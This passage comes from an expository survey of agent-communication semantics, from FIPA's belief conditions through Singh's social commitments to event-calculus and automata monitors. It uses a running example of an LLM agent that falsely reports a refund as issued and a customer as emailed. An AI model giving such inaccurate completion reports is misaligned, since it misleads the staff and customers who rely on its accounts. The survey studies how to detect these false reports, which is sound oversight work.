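The example is also easier than most completion reports, because the variable x belongs to the agent that reports on it, whereas a refund happens in another system. Wooldridge's method derives a theory from all the programs in the system, so a proof about refunds would need the payment service's program or a model of it. If the model left out rejections by the bank, the proof could certify an agent that reports a refund after every "queued". A model that allowed for every conceivable fault in the service might be too strict, since no answer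 from the service would then give the agent knowledge of a refund.

An LLM agent's program consists of a harness and a model with a vast number of numerical weights. Wooldridge's technique suits programs that a person can write out as assignments, tests and messages, and a program of eight such lines is far simpler than a language model. Wooldridge presented the language as a proof of concept, and claimed only that conformance testing is possible when a semantics has a computational interpretation.

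Agerri objected that Wooldridge's repair gave up too much, because people and agents send messages to achieve something and Wooldridge had reduced communication to a low-level exchange without intentions. The objection is fair if the aim is to explain why agents communicate. It matters less to someone checking whether a refund was sent, who doesn't need to know the agent's purposes if the agent's evidence is good.

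### Rules about replies

Belief conditions also ruled out messages that are useful in ordinary business. In Singh's example, a seller's agent ends a negotiation by repeating the agreed price to put it on record. FIPA's *inform* would not allow this message, because the seller knows the buyer already believes this is the price. By the same rule, an agent could not repeat "Refund issued" to an employee who it thought already believed it.

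Pitt and Mamdani (1999), in *A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language*, argued that mental attitudes have fundamental limitations as a basis for the meaning of messages, and defined meaning by protocols instead. In Agerri's account of their proposal, the meaning of a message is the receiver's intention to reply in a permitted way. A function called *reply* takes the message type, the protocol name and the current state of the conversation, and returns the message types allowed as an answer. After a *request*, for example, these might include *agree*, *refuse* and *inform-done*.

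The definition still mentions an intention, which an outsider cannot see. But an outsider with the log and the protocol can check whether the reply belongs to the permitted set. This makes testing much easier, though the test is weak. An agent that answers a *request* with *inform-done* has given a permitted reply whether or not it has done anything, so the false report on order 1182 would pass. Agerri makes the related criticism that procedural approaches often fail to give agents a meaningful set of messages.

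Pitt and Mamdani wanted to keep mental attitudes, but thought their proper role was to link what an agent "thinks" about a message's content to what it does in response. Their account therefore has both normative and informative specifications, the terms standards bodies use for binding rules and guidance. FIPA had made its belief conditions normative. Under a division like Pitt and Mamdani's, the rules about replies could bind every agent, while the account of beliefs could serve as guidance for developers.

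### Belief inside the agent

A programmer who wants an agent to send sensible messages has to decide what should trigger them, and a belief condition such as "report φ only if you believe φ" is a good design rule. Singh, the harshest of these critics, allowed designers to use beliefs and intentions in building their own agents, as long as the agents' public behaviour complied with the standard. Singh's replacement semantics would treat an assertion as a public commitment.

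Vieira and colleagues went further and made beliefs inspectable for agents written in the language AgentSpeak. Each agent has a belief base, which is a set of explicit facts that changes as the agent perceives its surroundings, and a library of plans that events can trigger. Two members of the team had already defined what it means for such an agent to believe, desire or intend something. The team used those definitions to specify how a message changes the receiver's mental state, precisely enough to implement. They knew of no earlier semantics of this kind for a speech-act language used in a real system.

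If the shop's agent were an AgentSpeak program, an inspector could open its belief base at the moment it reported the refund. If the belief base held only a record that the request was queued, the inspector could say that the agent had asserted something it did not believe. This could easily happen, because an AgentSpeak agent sends a message when it reaches that step in a plan, usually one written by a programmer, and nothing guarantees that the message matches the belief base. The programmer might also have added a rule that turns every "queued" into a belief that the customer has been paid. The agent's report would then be sincere even though the customer had not been paid.

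The method needs access to the agent's internals, and Vieira and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, it applies only to AgentSpeak agents, although designers of other languages could reuse the ideas. A firm that builds all its agents in AgentSpeak can therefore test a belief condition, but one that buys from a stranger cannot. Between 1998 and 2000, belief failed only as a compliance standard for agents of unknown construction.

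Many programmers had little use for the formal definitions anyway. Agerri notes that JADE, a software platform that implements FIPA's specifications, leaves out the formal semantics of the messages. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* names Agent Factory, 2APL and 3APL as agent programming tools that do not use it at all. As early as 1999, Labrou and colleagues complained that arguments over semantics had crowded out practical problems that developers needed to solve soon. In systems like these, *inform* is a label that a program attaches to a message, and it is up to the programmer whether the sender has any grounds for the content.

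## 1999 to 2013: treating an assertion as a public commitment

A standard for agent messages can define *inform* by what the sender becomes answerable for, without mentioning beliefs. If a seller's agent writes "goods shipped", the buyer can hold the seller to that statement, whatever the seller's software believed at the time. From the late 1990s, several groups based such definitions on the social commitment, a publicly recorded undertaking by one agent to another that something is or will be true.

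AI researchers already used the word "commitment" for an agent's persistence with its own plans, as in Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals. A social commitment is a relation between two parties, and it can exist without any matching goal or belief. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to every passenger, but it cannot have the goal of boarding them all.

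### Debtor, creditor, context and content

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as

C(x, y, G, p).

Agent x, the debtor, is committed to agent y, the creditor, that p holds or will hold. G is the context group, the organisation or community in which x makes the commitment and whose rules apply to it. The creditor need not be the one who benefits. On order 1182, for example, the agent is the debtor and the shop employee is the creditor, but the money goes to the customer. The context group could be the shop or a marketplace where the shop trades.

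Singh defines six operations on commitments:

| Operation | Who performs it | The commitment to refund order 1182 |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Usually the debtor | The agent agrees to make the refund |
| Discharge | Nobody separately: it happens when p comes true | The customer gets the money |
| Cancel | The debtor, if the group's rules allow it | The agent withdraws from the task |
| Release | The creditor or the context group | The employee drops the request |
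| Delegate | The new debtor or the context group | A second agent takes over the refund |
| Assign | The present creditor, if authorised, or the context group | The employee hands the case to a colleague |

Discharge matters most for completion reports. A debtor can create or cancel a commitment by sending the right message, but it usually can't discharge one that way, because whether p holds depends on the world, not on what any agent thinks, unless p is itself about a mental state. So an agent that writes "Refund issued" is still committed to making the refund if no money has arrived. In Smith and Cohen's account, the employee drops the goal on believing the report. When the report is treated as a public commitment, the employee may stop chasing the refund, but the agent still owes it.

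### Three commitments in one message

Singh's social semantics turns Habermas's three claims (that a statement is true, sincere and justified) into commitments. When x informs y that p, x takes on the three commitments below. Singh omits G from the formulas where it is only the context.

- **Objective:** C(x, y, p). The sender is committed to the receiver that p is true.
- **Subjective:** C(x, y, xBp). The sender is committed to the receiver that it believes p.
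- **Practical:** C(x, G, inform(x, y, p) ⇝ p). The sender is committed to the whole group that its informing y of p implies p.

Singh explains the practical commitment as meaning that the sender has "reason to know" the content, but the formula is stricter. The arrow ⇝ stands for strict implication, which here requires p to be true in every state similar to one in which x sends the message. A sender who guesses right once keeps the objective commitment but breaks the practical one. The practical commitment is thus close to Wooldridge's condition that the sender must know p.

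The receiver can challenge the objective commitment by checking the fact. To challenge the subjective one, it has to work out what the sender believes from other things the sender says or does, such as a contradictory statement at about the same time. That is reliable only if the receiver can assume a lot about how the sender works. In an open system it can't, so Singh rules out the subjective part there, and argues that belief-based standards failed because they relied almost entirely on it. The receiver takes a challenge to the practical commitment to an outside authority, either the context group or, more realistically in a distributed system, a leader that acts for it.

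Applied to order 1182, the three commitments come out as follows:

| Commitment | "Refund issued" | "Customer emailed" | Evidence for a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Broken: the customer has no money | Broken: no email went out | Bank statement, inbox |
| Subjective | Unknown | Unknown | The agent's other statements and actions |
| Practical | Broken: "queued" does not guarantee payment | Broken: the agent never called the email tool | Transcript |

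If an agent sincerely took "queued" to mean "paid", its claim that the refund was paid complies with FIPA's definition of *inform*. Under Singh's definition, the claim breaks two of the three commitments, and the employee can show this without knowing what the agent believed.

If the bank had accepted the refund and paid at once, the objective commitment would have held. The practical one would still have failed, assuming the agent always writes "issued" after "queued". The objective commitment is enough for someone who only wants to know whether this customer has the money, but the practical one is more useful to a shop deciding whether to trust the agent with the next hundred refunds. The practical commitment is also harder to test, because one message is little evidence of what the agent would do in similar situations. The shop would need the transcript, and preferably the agent's record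 on other orders.

### Commitments as objects with a life cycle

Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, turned the idea into something a programmer could build. Each commitment is a software object that other agents can inspect, with fields for its debtor, creditor, content, any condition and current state. The content has four parts:

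- a statement, such as "the customer receives the refund";
- a time interval;
- a mode, which fixes whether the statement must be true throughout the interval or only at some point in it;
- a truth value, which starts as undefined until a component called the notifier sets it to true or false.

A commitment is *active* while the truth value of its content is undefined, *fulfilled* if the value becomes true, and *violated* if it becomes false. An agent that informs another of p creates an active commitment with p as its content. A request instead creates a *precommitment*, which the receiver can accept or reject, because one agent cannot simply commit another. If the receiver performs the action without replying, the precommitment becomes fulfilled directly.

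In this scheme only the creditor can cancel an active commitment, whereas Singh lets the debtor cancel it within the group's rules. The stricter rule suits reports better, because an agent free to cancel "Refund issued" after learning that the bank had rejected the refund could avoid every violation this way.

Suppose the employee asks on Monday for a refund by Friday, the bank rejects the first attempt, and a second attempt succeeds. The table tracks the resulting commitments, assuming a notifier that always has accurate information about where the money is.

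| Event | Commitment to make the refund | Commitment created by the report |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the employee requests the refund | Precommitment | None |
| Monday: the agent accepts | Active | None |
| Monday: the agent reports "Refund issued" | Active | Violated |
| Wednesday: the bank rejects the refund | Active | Violated |
| Thursday: a second attempt succeeds | Fulfilled | Violated |

The agent did the job on time, but its report was false when sent. With two commitments, an observer can record both facts. Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, calls a commitment to bring something about "practical" (a different use of the word from the one above) and a commitment that something is the case "dialectical". Fornara and Colombetti do not separate the two in their definitions, and they admit that in their system, promising to do something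 is the same as informing someone that one will do it.

### Claims about the past

One of Fornara and Colombetti's sample statements is "it rained yesterday". The period it describes is over before anyone speaks, so the commitment is fulfilled or violated as soon as the speaker makes it. A promise to pay by Friday is different because the debtor still has until Friday to fulfil it. A completion report is like the statement about rain. Nothing the agent does afterwards can change whether the report was true when the agent sent it, so checking it requires only evidence of what had happened by then.

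A working system would often still list such a report as active, because the notifier had not determined whether it was true. The value "undefined" then covers both facts that are not yet settled and facts that nobody has checked. The creditor of a promise may only need to wait to learn whether it is kept, but someone has to check whether a report is true.

The notifier also cannot change a truth value after setting it. If it treated "queued" as proof of payment, it would mark the report as fulfilled and could not correct the record when the bank rejected the payment on Wednesday. The later *Defining Interaction Protocols using a Commitment-based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2003) lets the notifier set the value before an interval ends, but only where it can infer that the outcome is already certain, which it could not do from "queued".

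Fornara and Colombetti also require that a well-designed protocol never end while a commitment is still active. By that rule, the conversation about order 1182 is not over when the agent sends its report, because nobody has yet established whether the report is true. An LLM agent's loop normally ends with the report.

A checker also has to account for when a claim was made. In Singh's 2008 logic, a commitment stops being active as soon as its content is true. Singh calls statements such as "the payment has been made" stable because once they become true they stay true, but they can be false when first reported. If the agent reports "Refund issued" on Monday and the money arrives on Thursday, the content becomes true on Thursday and discharges the commitment. The logic then treats the early report like any other discharged commitment, so it would not expose a seller that habitually announces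 "goods shipped" three days too soon. Singh notes that many applications would need explicit timestamps. A checker should therefore write the time of the report into the commitment's content, as in "The customer had the refund by noon on Monday", which stays false whatever happens on Thursday.

Mario Verdicchio and Colombetti (2004) added operators for the past to a standard logic of branching time, and used it to define when a commitment is fulfilled or violated. *Communication languages for multiagent systems* defines an existing library of message types in terms of commitments, which shows that a commitment-based standard could have kept familiar messages and replaced only their definitions.

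### Who decides whether p is true?

Fornara and Colombetti leave the hardest part to the notifier and say little about how it would work. This is a small gap in an online auction, one of their main examples, because the auction software has access to every bid. A notifier for refunds would need access to the bank's records.

Singh has the context group settle disputes between debtor and creditor, acting as a "court of appeals". On eBay, for example, a buyer who never receives the goods can turn to the marketplace, which might penalise the seller. But an arbiter can rule only on what it can find out. Singh describes a merchant that commits to sending the oldest cello string in its stock. Nobody outside the firm could tell whether it had done so, and Singh advises against writing such details into commitments. Completion reports often contain claims of this type, and a public definition of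 *inform* does not make the facts behind them public. If the refund agent had added "I checked the customer's account first", the arbiter could not verify that from the bank statement and would need the harness's log.

The arbiter should also be independent. If the shop runs the harness and another company supplies the agent, the shop holds most of the evidence and is a party to the dispute.

Sometimes the two sides disagree about which commitments exist. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011; journal publication 2013) raises this problem. Messages can cross in transit, so a customer may conclude from the messages it has seen that a merchant must deliver, while the merchant concludes from those it has seen that it need not. Programs that track commitments from observed events have to allow for such disagreements.

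### Commitments without sanctions

*An ontology of social control tools (2006)* points out that systems built on commitments assume that agents respect them, and it sets out kinds of sanction that could encourage this. Frank Dignum, one of the nine researchers, argued that replacing beliefs with commitments only moves the problem, because nothing in the theory connects an agent's commitments with its behaviour. In Dignum's view, a broken commitment should trigger a reaction from other agents or the environment.

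Amit Chopra answered that a commitment only has to make it possible to tell whether an agent complied. A sanction, a warning or nothing may follow a breach, but someone must establish the breach before choosing among these. This seems right for checking, because the employee can use the bank's records to show that "Refund issued" was false even if the agent faces no penalty.

Penalties matter more to someone who wants to rely on reports without checking each one, but they work only if they exceed what the debtor gains by breaking its word. The airline in Singh's example compensates the passengers it turns away and still makes a profit on average.

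*A new semantics for ACL based on commitments and penalties* (Amgoud and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2008) makes the penalty part of a message's meaning. Each speech act creates a commitment and sets a penalty for violating it, and the paper defines for each act which arguments would establish a violation. Fornara and Colombetti had deliberately kept sanctions out of their definitions. They later suggested that the institution in which agents communicate could impose sanctions or spread word of an agent's reputation. Separating sanctions from meaning lets two shops agree on what "refund issued" means and still punish false reports differently.

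Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis, also among the nine, doubted that asserting something is an undertaking. They accepted that what an agent asserts *ought* to be true, but only in the sense that meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven. In their view, an assertion that works as it should reliably indicates the facts, which is different from a personal obligation. Singh replied that they had considered only commitments to act and overlooked dialectical commitments.

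The disagreement hardly changes how anyone would test the report on order 1182, because on either view the report is defective if the customer has not received the money. It does affect what should happen next, because a faulty indicator needs to be repaired, whereas someone has to answer for a broken commitment.

### Publicly expressed beliefs

Some researchers looked for a middle position that kept beliefs but made them public. Gaudou, Herzig and Longin (2006), in *Grounding and the expression of belief*, start from the observation that anyone who asserts p expresses a belief in p, even when lying. They call a statement "grounded" for a group if the members have publicly expressed it and accepted it as true. G_K A means that A is grounded for group K. For a single agent i, G_i A simply means that i believes A. When agent i informs someone that A while the group K is listening, the main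 effect is

G_K G_i A,

that is, it is grounded for K that i believes A. This happens at once and needs no discussion. The listeners may privately think that i is lying, but they cannot deny that i has committed itself to the belief.

A claim about the world, such as "the refund has been issued", becomes grounded for a group only when every member has expressed it. If an AI agent makes this claim and an employee replies, "Good, so the customer has the money", the claim is grounded between them, even if the bank has paid nothing. An auditor who later reads the conversation can establish who publicly stood behind the claim, but would still have to ask the bank whether it was true.

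Gaudou and colleagues also replace FIPA's private preconditions with public ones. FIPA requires the sender to believe A, while their version requires that the sender has not already expressed, in front of the same group, that it does not believe A. The full precondition also excludes some pointless messages, such as those repeating a belief the sender has already expressed. An observer can check these conditions from the messages alone.

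This test catches agents that contradict themselves, but not agents whose reports are consistently false. A false report of "Customer emailed" passes unless the agent has contradicted it. The test also applies to only one group at a time, so the agent could tell the employee that the refund has gone through and tell the accounts department that it has not, without contradicting itself in either conversation. The test is therefore much weaker than Singh's objective commitment, but it is useful to an observer who has the messages and no access to the bank.

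*A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language* (Gaudou, Herzig and colleagues, 2006) bases FIPA's own language on social attitudes. *ACL Semantics Between Social Commitments and Mental Attitudes* (Boella, 2006) publicly attributes beliefs and goals to the roles agents play in a dialogue, so that developers could reuse logics and software written for FIPA. *Logical formalization of social commitments* (2009) gives two reasons for reintroducing beliefs: researchers had no clear shared definition of a commitment, and commitments had no connection with how agents reason.

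### The 2013 consensus and the standard in use

*Research Directions in Agent Communication* contains seven position statements by nine researchers, followed by their responses to one another. They disagreed about sanctions, conventions and much else, but agreed that the meaning of messages in open systems must rest on social concepts instead of mental ones, and that FIPA's semantics is unsuitable for specifying protocols in open settings. They also agreed that commitment is an important concept for defining what agents' messages mean, though possibly not the only one needed.

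By then, Singh wanted to give up the search for universal message types. A price quote on a stock market may only report the last trade, while in a shop it is usually an offer to sell. Singh proposed that each community define its own messages by the commitments they create. Likewise, a general definition of *inform* can't settle what "issued" means on order 1182, but the shop and its payment provider could agree on one meaning.

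In about 2001 or 2002, FIPA asked for alternatives to its belief-based model that would rely on publicly accessible facts instead of mental states. Jones and Colombetti were among those who replied. According to Jones and Artikis, some important figures in FIPA were enthusiastic, but the organisation did not follow up and later confirmed the belief-based model as its standard.

The commitment approach also lacked software. Chopra and colleagues report that researchers had applied commitments to car insurance and foreign exchange, but developers had no ready-made tools for them and fell back on lower-level methods. FIPA ACL therefore remained the working standard in 2013, although JADE used only its message types and the nine researchers had rejected its definitions for open systems.

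## 1999 to 2015: checking compliance by watching events

If *inform* creates a public commitment, an observer can say what would breach it, but still needs a way to find a breach in a record of messages. *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* (Venkatraman and Singh, 1999) presents a method for doing this without access to any agent's program.

The method adapts model checking, in which software searches a model of a system for violations of a stated rule. Venkatraman and Singh build the model from the messages that agents exchange in an actual run, whereas engineers normally derive it from a program before running it. Checking a run can prove that some agent does not comply, but it cannot prove that every agent complies, since an agent that follows the rules in one run may break them in other circumstances.

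### Rules for a fish market

In their example, an auctioneer announces a price for a bucket of fish, and each bidder answers Yes or No. If exactly one bidder says Yes, that bidder gets the fish at that price. The auctioneer lowers the price if nobody says Yes and raises it if several do.

Each message has a meaning in terms of commitments. By announcing a price, the auctioneer commits to selling to a bidder who turns out to be the only one to say Yes. A bidder who says Yes commits to paying on receiving the fish. A No commits nobody to anything. Venkatraman and Singh write these conditions in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time. With two bidders, the auctioneer's promise to bidder 1 is roughly

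AG(yes₁ ∧ ¬yes₂ → AF fish₁).

Here A means "in every possible future", G means "always" and F means "eventually". So whenever bidder 1 says Yes and bidder 2 does not, bidder 1 must eventually get the fish. (The original has an extra step, in which the auctioneer first separately commits to deliver.) Other rules allow for exceptions, such as one that the bidder does not have to pay if the fish is spoiled.

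The method also specifies who must receive each message. A debtor that cancels a commitment must tell the creditor, and a debtor that delegates one must tell both the creditor and the new debtor. The creditor therefore always receives the message that creates a commitment and the message that ends it.

### Ordering messages without a shared clock

An observer also needs to know which messages could have influenced which others. Clocks on different computers disagree, and messages from different senders can arrive in any order. Venkatraman and Singh therefore use vector clocks. Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every agent in the system, all starting at zero, and follows three rules:

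1. When it sends or receives a message, it adds 1 to its own counter.
2. It attaches the whole list, as a stamp, to every message it sends.
3. When it receives a message, it also raises any of its counters that are lower than those in the stamp.

One stamp is later than another if none of its counters is lower and at least one is higher. In that case, information could have passed from the earlier event to the later one. This relation is called potential causality, since the agent may have ignored what it received. If neither stamp is later, neither event can have influenced the other through the stamped messages.

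### A breach that one observer can prove and another cannot

In the following run, A is the auctioneer, B1 and B2 are the bidders, and the counters in each stamp are in the order [A, B1, B2].

| Message | Stamp | Who has it on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A offers B1 the fish at 40 | [1,0,0] | A, B1 |
| 2. A offers B2 the fish at 40 | [2,0,0] | A, B2 |
| 3. B1 says Yes | [1,2,0] | A, B1 |
| 4. B2 says No | [2,0,2] | A, B2 |
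| 5. A delivers the fish to B1 | [5,2,2] | A, B1 |
| 6. B1 refuses to pay | [5,4,2] | A, B1 |

Neither bidder's reply is later than the other's, so neither can have influenced the other. The delivery is later than both, as it should be, because A needed both replies before it could sell.

A can prove that B1 broke its commitment because A's record contains the Yes that bound B1, the delivery that made the payment due, and the refusal. B2 has only the offer it received and its own No, so it cannot tell that anything went wrong.

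Suppose that after message 4, A raises the price to 45 and never delivers. A has broken its promise, since B1 was the only bidder to say Yes. But B1 cannot prove it, because its record would be the same if B2 had also said Yes and the increase were legitimate. That record contains the first offer, B1's own Yes and the new price, stamped [5,2,2]. The last counter in the stamp shows that B2 received the offer and replied, but not what it replied. The two bidders can prove the breach by pooling their records, since B2's record includes its No.

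Venkatraman and Singh prove that an observer can reach the right verdict from its own record if that record covers all the commitments the rule mentions, and that a group can pool its records to meet this condition. In a traditional market where everyone shouts, anyone within earshot could do the check alone.

The check treats each recorded message as a state, orders the states by their stamps and runs a standard model-checking algorithm. Some messages have no fixed order, and the number of possible orders can grow exponentially. Venkatraman and Singh prove that their method doesn't need to consider every order, because the messages that create and finally end a commitment always lie on one causal chain. An observer can also delete messages about commitments that have already ended, which keeps its record short.

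All of this assumes that every message arrives and that no agent is malicious or forges its stamps, which are strong assumptions in a market of strangers. Venkatraman and Singh left dishonest agents to future work, and suggested that an authority settling a dispute might ask for certified logs.

### Breach by silence

In the table, B1 refuses to pay. If it had stayed silent, A would have found it harder to prove a violation, because a commitment to pay "eventually" leaves B1 free to pay tomorrow. Vector clocks do not help, since they record the order of events, not their dates. Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012), in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, criticised the 1999 method for this reason.

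Mallya, Yolum and Singh, in *Resolving Commitments Among Autonomous Agents*, added time intervals to commitments and worked out when an observer can know the outcome. If an agent promises a refund by Friday, the observer can confirm success as soon as the money arrives but can establish a breach only after Friday ends. If the agent promises to keep a network running all day Friday, one outage is enough to establish a breach, but the observer has to wait until the end of the day to confirm success.

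Some promises expire before anyone can use them. In one of their examples, a customer rents a car on a Friday from a company that guarantees it for two days and promises a replacement if it breaks down. The company is closed at the weekend, so if the car breaks down on Saturday, the company can no longer replace it within the guarantee period. An LLM agent that promised to correct any false report before the end of its session would have the same problem with order 1182, because the bank rejects the refund after the session ends.

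### Monitors in the event calculus

Chesani and colleagues built a monitor that handles such deadlines. It uses the event calculus, a logic for working out how events change the world. Kowalski and Sergot proposed this logic in 1986, according to *Reactive Event Calculus for Monitoring Global Computing Applications* (Bragaglia, Chesani and colleagues, 2012). The basic elements of the calculus are events, which happen at a point in time, and fluents, facts that can start and stop being true. Pressing a light switch is an event, and "the light is on" is a fluent. Given the starting conditions and a log of events, the calculus's rules determine which fluents are true at any time.

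Yolum and Singh had already written commitments in this logic. *Computational logics and verification techniques of multi-agent commitments* (El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues) describes how they used a planner to compute sequences of actions that lead to a desired outcome. Chesani and colleagues instead wanted to follow a system while it runs, so they made each commitment's state (active, satisfied, violated or cancelled) a fluent that events could change.

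Suppose that x is committed to y to bring about p between times T1 and T2. The main rules are:

| Change of state | Event at time T | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Start → active | An event that creates the commitment, such as accepting a request | T is before T1 |
| Active → satisfied | An event that makes p true | T is between T1 and T2, inclusive |
| Active → violated | Any event | T is after T2 |

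In the notation of the event calculus, the rule for fulfilling a commitment C is

discharge(E, C, T) ← active(C, T) ∧ T1 ≤ T ≤ T2 ∧ initiates(E, p, T),

that is, event E discharges C at time T if C is active, T falls within the agreed period and E makes p true.

If the agent on order 1182 accepts the request at hour 0 with a deadline of hour 72, the commitment becomes active at once, and a payment at hour 50 would satisfy it. The monitor recalculates only when an event arrives, so if no payment arrives and the next event happens at hour 80, it reports the violation eight hours late. Chesani and colleagues suggest scheduling an alarm event just after the deadline.

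The main demonstration is a car rental. John rents a car from day 10 to day 20 and reports a breakdown on day 13. The monitor marks the agency's guarantee of a working car as violated and creates two new commitments for the agency, to pay John $200 and to replace the car by day 15. The agency replaces it on day 18, three days late, which is a second violation and costs the agency another $20 per day of delay.

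The monitor was fast enough for a business of this size. On a laptop, it processed 6,000 events for 200 customers in under five minutes, and the slowest event took 0.29 seconds. With 20,000 cars instead of 200, the slowest event took about 2.5 seconds. Processing also slows as the log grows, because the monitor keeps every event.

The framework is designed for promises, and completion reports don't fit it well. The period for fulfilling a commitment must begin after the event that creates the commitment. "Refund issued" is about the past, so the monitor can't represent it as a commitment. A developer could add a separate rule that marks a report of p as false if p does not hold when the agent sends the report. This would be a small addition because the event calculus already calculates whether p holds.

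The monitor also assumes that events happen one at a time. If the employee cancels the refund at the moment the customer is paid, the rules do not determine whether the commitment is cancelled or satisfied. Chesani and colleagues leave that choice open because they think the right answer may depend on the application.

### Monitors built from automata

*Commitment Monitoring in a Multiagent System* (Verdicchio and Spoletini, 2007) also argues that commitments need a monitoring system to check whether agents fulfil them. *An automata-based monitoring technique for commitment-based multi-agent systems* (Spoletini, 2009) describes a module that works alongside a single agent to protect it. One component, the Word Composer, observes messages and turns the significant ones into a time-stamped sequence, which automata theorists call a word. The other, the Word Analyzer, checks this sequence against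 rules in linear temporal logic, which describes a single course of events.

An automaton is a machine that has a limited number of states and changes state in response to each input. A simple one for refunds could have the states "nothing owed" and "refund owed". An accepted request would move it to "refund owed", and paying the refund would move it back.

Such a monitor must report a result partway through a run. Suppose the agent must eventually pay but has not yet done so. Chesani and colleagues discuss two options. In a three-valued logic, the result is "unknown" because the agent may still pay. A logic for finite records returns "violated", but only for the part of the run observed so far. For order 1182, "unknown" is the better answer while the refund is in the queue, although it gives the employee nothing to act on.

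Chesani and colleagues suspect that Spoletini and Verdicchio's technique would scale badly because it builds a new automaton whenever a relevant event arrives, but they did not test this.

### A message about an action is not the action

All these methods assume that the recorded events really happened. In the car rental example, a rule ends the fluent "the car works" when John gives notice of a breakdown, and the monitor has no other information about the car. A customer whose car was running perfectly could send the same notice, and the monitor would report that the agency was in breach and owed him $200.

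The 1999 method has the same weakness. Venkatraman and Singh represent fulfilment as a message from the debtor to the creditor, and assume the debtor sends it only when the promised condition is true. Mallya and colleagues likewise treat the operation that discharges a commitment as equivalent to the condition coming true. If an agent's message "Refund issued" counted as that operation, the monitor would mark the refund as complete based only on a claim by the agent it is supposed to check.

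The assumption does little harm in the fish market because the creditor, B1, receives the goods and knows whether it has a bucket of fish. On order 1182, the creditor is the employee, who does not notice when the customer's money does not arrive, so someone other than the agent has to record the payment itself.

Missing records can also cause a monitor to make mistakes. Chesani and colleagues' version of the event calculus uses negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the monitor cannot derive it, and facts start out false unless the developer specifies otherwise. If a payment service pays the customer but a broken connection keeps its log from reaching the monitor, the monitor will report a violation once the deadline passes, which can make an honest agent look dishonest.

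### Working with partial evidence

A monitor can also leave an outcome open until better evidence arrives. *Monitoring the Execution of a Multi-Agent Plan*, by Micalizio and Torasso, describes such a monitor for teams of agents carrying out a shared plan, where observations do not always show whether each action succeeded. Certain target actions later provide enough information to settle the pending outcomes within a limited time.

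For example, if a robot loads a box onto a truck, an observer can infer that an earlier robot brought the box to the loading bay. A similar inference could settle some claims by LLM agents. If an agent reports creating a file and a later program reads that file, the file must have existed by then. But nothing later in the agent's session depends on whether the customer got the refund, so that claim would stay pending until someone checked the payment records.

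Micalizio and Torasso's agents also cooperate, so they have no reason to hide a failure, whereas a seller that has not shipped the goods might have one. An inference from a later action is safe only if the agent could not have produced the same evidence another way. In the file example, a second program might have created the file.

### Routing every action through a mediator

Designers can avoid much of this guesswork by making agents act through a mediator that keeps the record. An electronic institution is a system with explicit rules for its agents. In some designs, agents can reach one another only through software that forwards permitted messages and blocks the rest. Such a mediator can prevent some violations, for instance by rejecting a bid that arrives before the auction opens.

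Venkatraman and Singh use a limited form of this. They assume that each agent has a proxy, a piece of software between it and the rest of the system, that makes the agent follow the basic order of the conversation. They avoid sending all messages through one central router because that would give up many of the advantages of a distributed system and, in an open market, would require competing firms to trust whoever runs the router.

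A mediator, like Fornara and Colombetti's notifier, has conclusive evidence only of actions inside the system, such as bids. It can record that a seller pressed "shipped" but not that a lorry left the warehouse.

The harness around an LLM agent is this type of mediator because it can refuse the model's tool calls as well as record them. Its record of order 1182 cannot show what the bank did after the payment service returned "queued".

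### The log entries for order 1182

To check the message "Refund issued and customer emailed", a monitor would need entries from several parties:

| Log entry | Who should supply it | Why the monitor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request and the agent's acceptance | Harness | They create the commitments and set any deadline |
| The refund call and the answer "queued" | Harness, confirmed by the payment service | They show that the agent asked for the refund |
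| The bank's payment or rejection | Bank, through the payment service | It settles whether the customer got the money |
| All outgoing emails for the order | Mail server | They show whether an email went out |
| The agent's final message, with the time | Harness | It fixes what the agent claimed and when |
| An alarm at the deadline | The monitor's own clock | It exposes a refund that never arrives |

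The agent supplies nothing in these entries except the wording of its own messages. The email entry has to list every email from the relevant period, or a true claim could look false.

No single party is likely to have all of this, so the parties may have to pool their records, as in the fish market. The employee and the customer together could show that both claims are false, but they would need the harness log to learn whether the agent had tried to send the email. If the parties do not trust each other's logs, signed tool records can help them detect later tampering.

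Vector clocks could also help show whether the agent had grounds for its report. Suppose the agent and the payment service stamp their events in the order [agent, service]. The service returns "queued" at [1,2], and the agent writes "Refund issued" at [3,2]. If the service then records a successful payment at [1,3], neither of the last two stamps is later than the other, so the agent cannot have learned of the payment through the stamped messages before it wrote the report. The report might be true, but the agent would have been guessing. With an LLM agent, it can be simpler to check the transcript, because it shows which tool results the model had received before it wrote its final message.

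Finding a breach does not always identify who is responsible for it. The shop's agent relied on the payment service, which relied on the bank. Kafalı and Torroni (2018) study who is accountable when one party delegates a contractual commitment to another and someone violates it. The bank's rejection may explain why the customer has no money, but the agent reported the refund as issued when the payment service had answered only "queued".

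## 2000 to 2015: proving properties of protocols in advance

A run-time monitor can report a breach only after it has happened, but a protocol's designer may want to know beforehand whether a breach is possible under the rules. Model checking in its usual form is used to check this, because the software examines every run that a model of the protocol allows.

The standard test case was NetBill, a system for selling cheap information goods, such as journal articles, over the Internet. Cox, Tygar and Sirbu designed it so that a customer pays if and only if the goods arrive intact (*NetBill Security and Transaction Protocol*, 1995). The merchant sends the goods encrypted, and the customer gets the key only after NetBill's server has moved the money.

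### Checking a purchase

Researchers who studied commitments usually left out the encryption and looked at who owes what. The table simplifies a version by El Kholy, El Menshawy and colleagues from *Formal Specification and Automatic Verification of Conditional Commitments* (2015).

| State | Situation | Possible next steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No deal | The customer asks for a quote (to 1) |
| 1 | The merchant has a request | The merchant quotes a price (to 2) |
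| 2 | The customer has a quote | The customer rejects it (to 0) or accepts it (to 3) |
| 3 | The customer has promised to pay if the goods arrive | The merchant delivers (to 4) |
| 4 | The customer owes payment | The customer pays (to 5) or refuses (to 6) |
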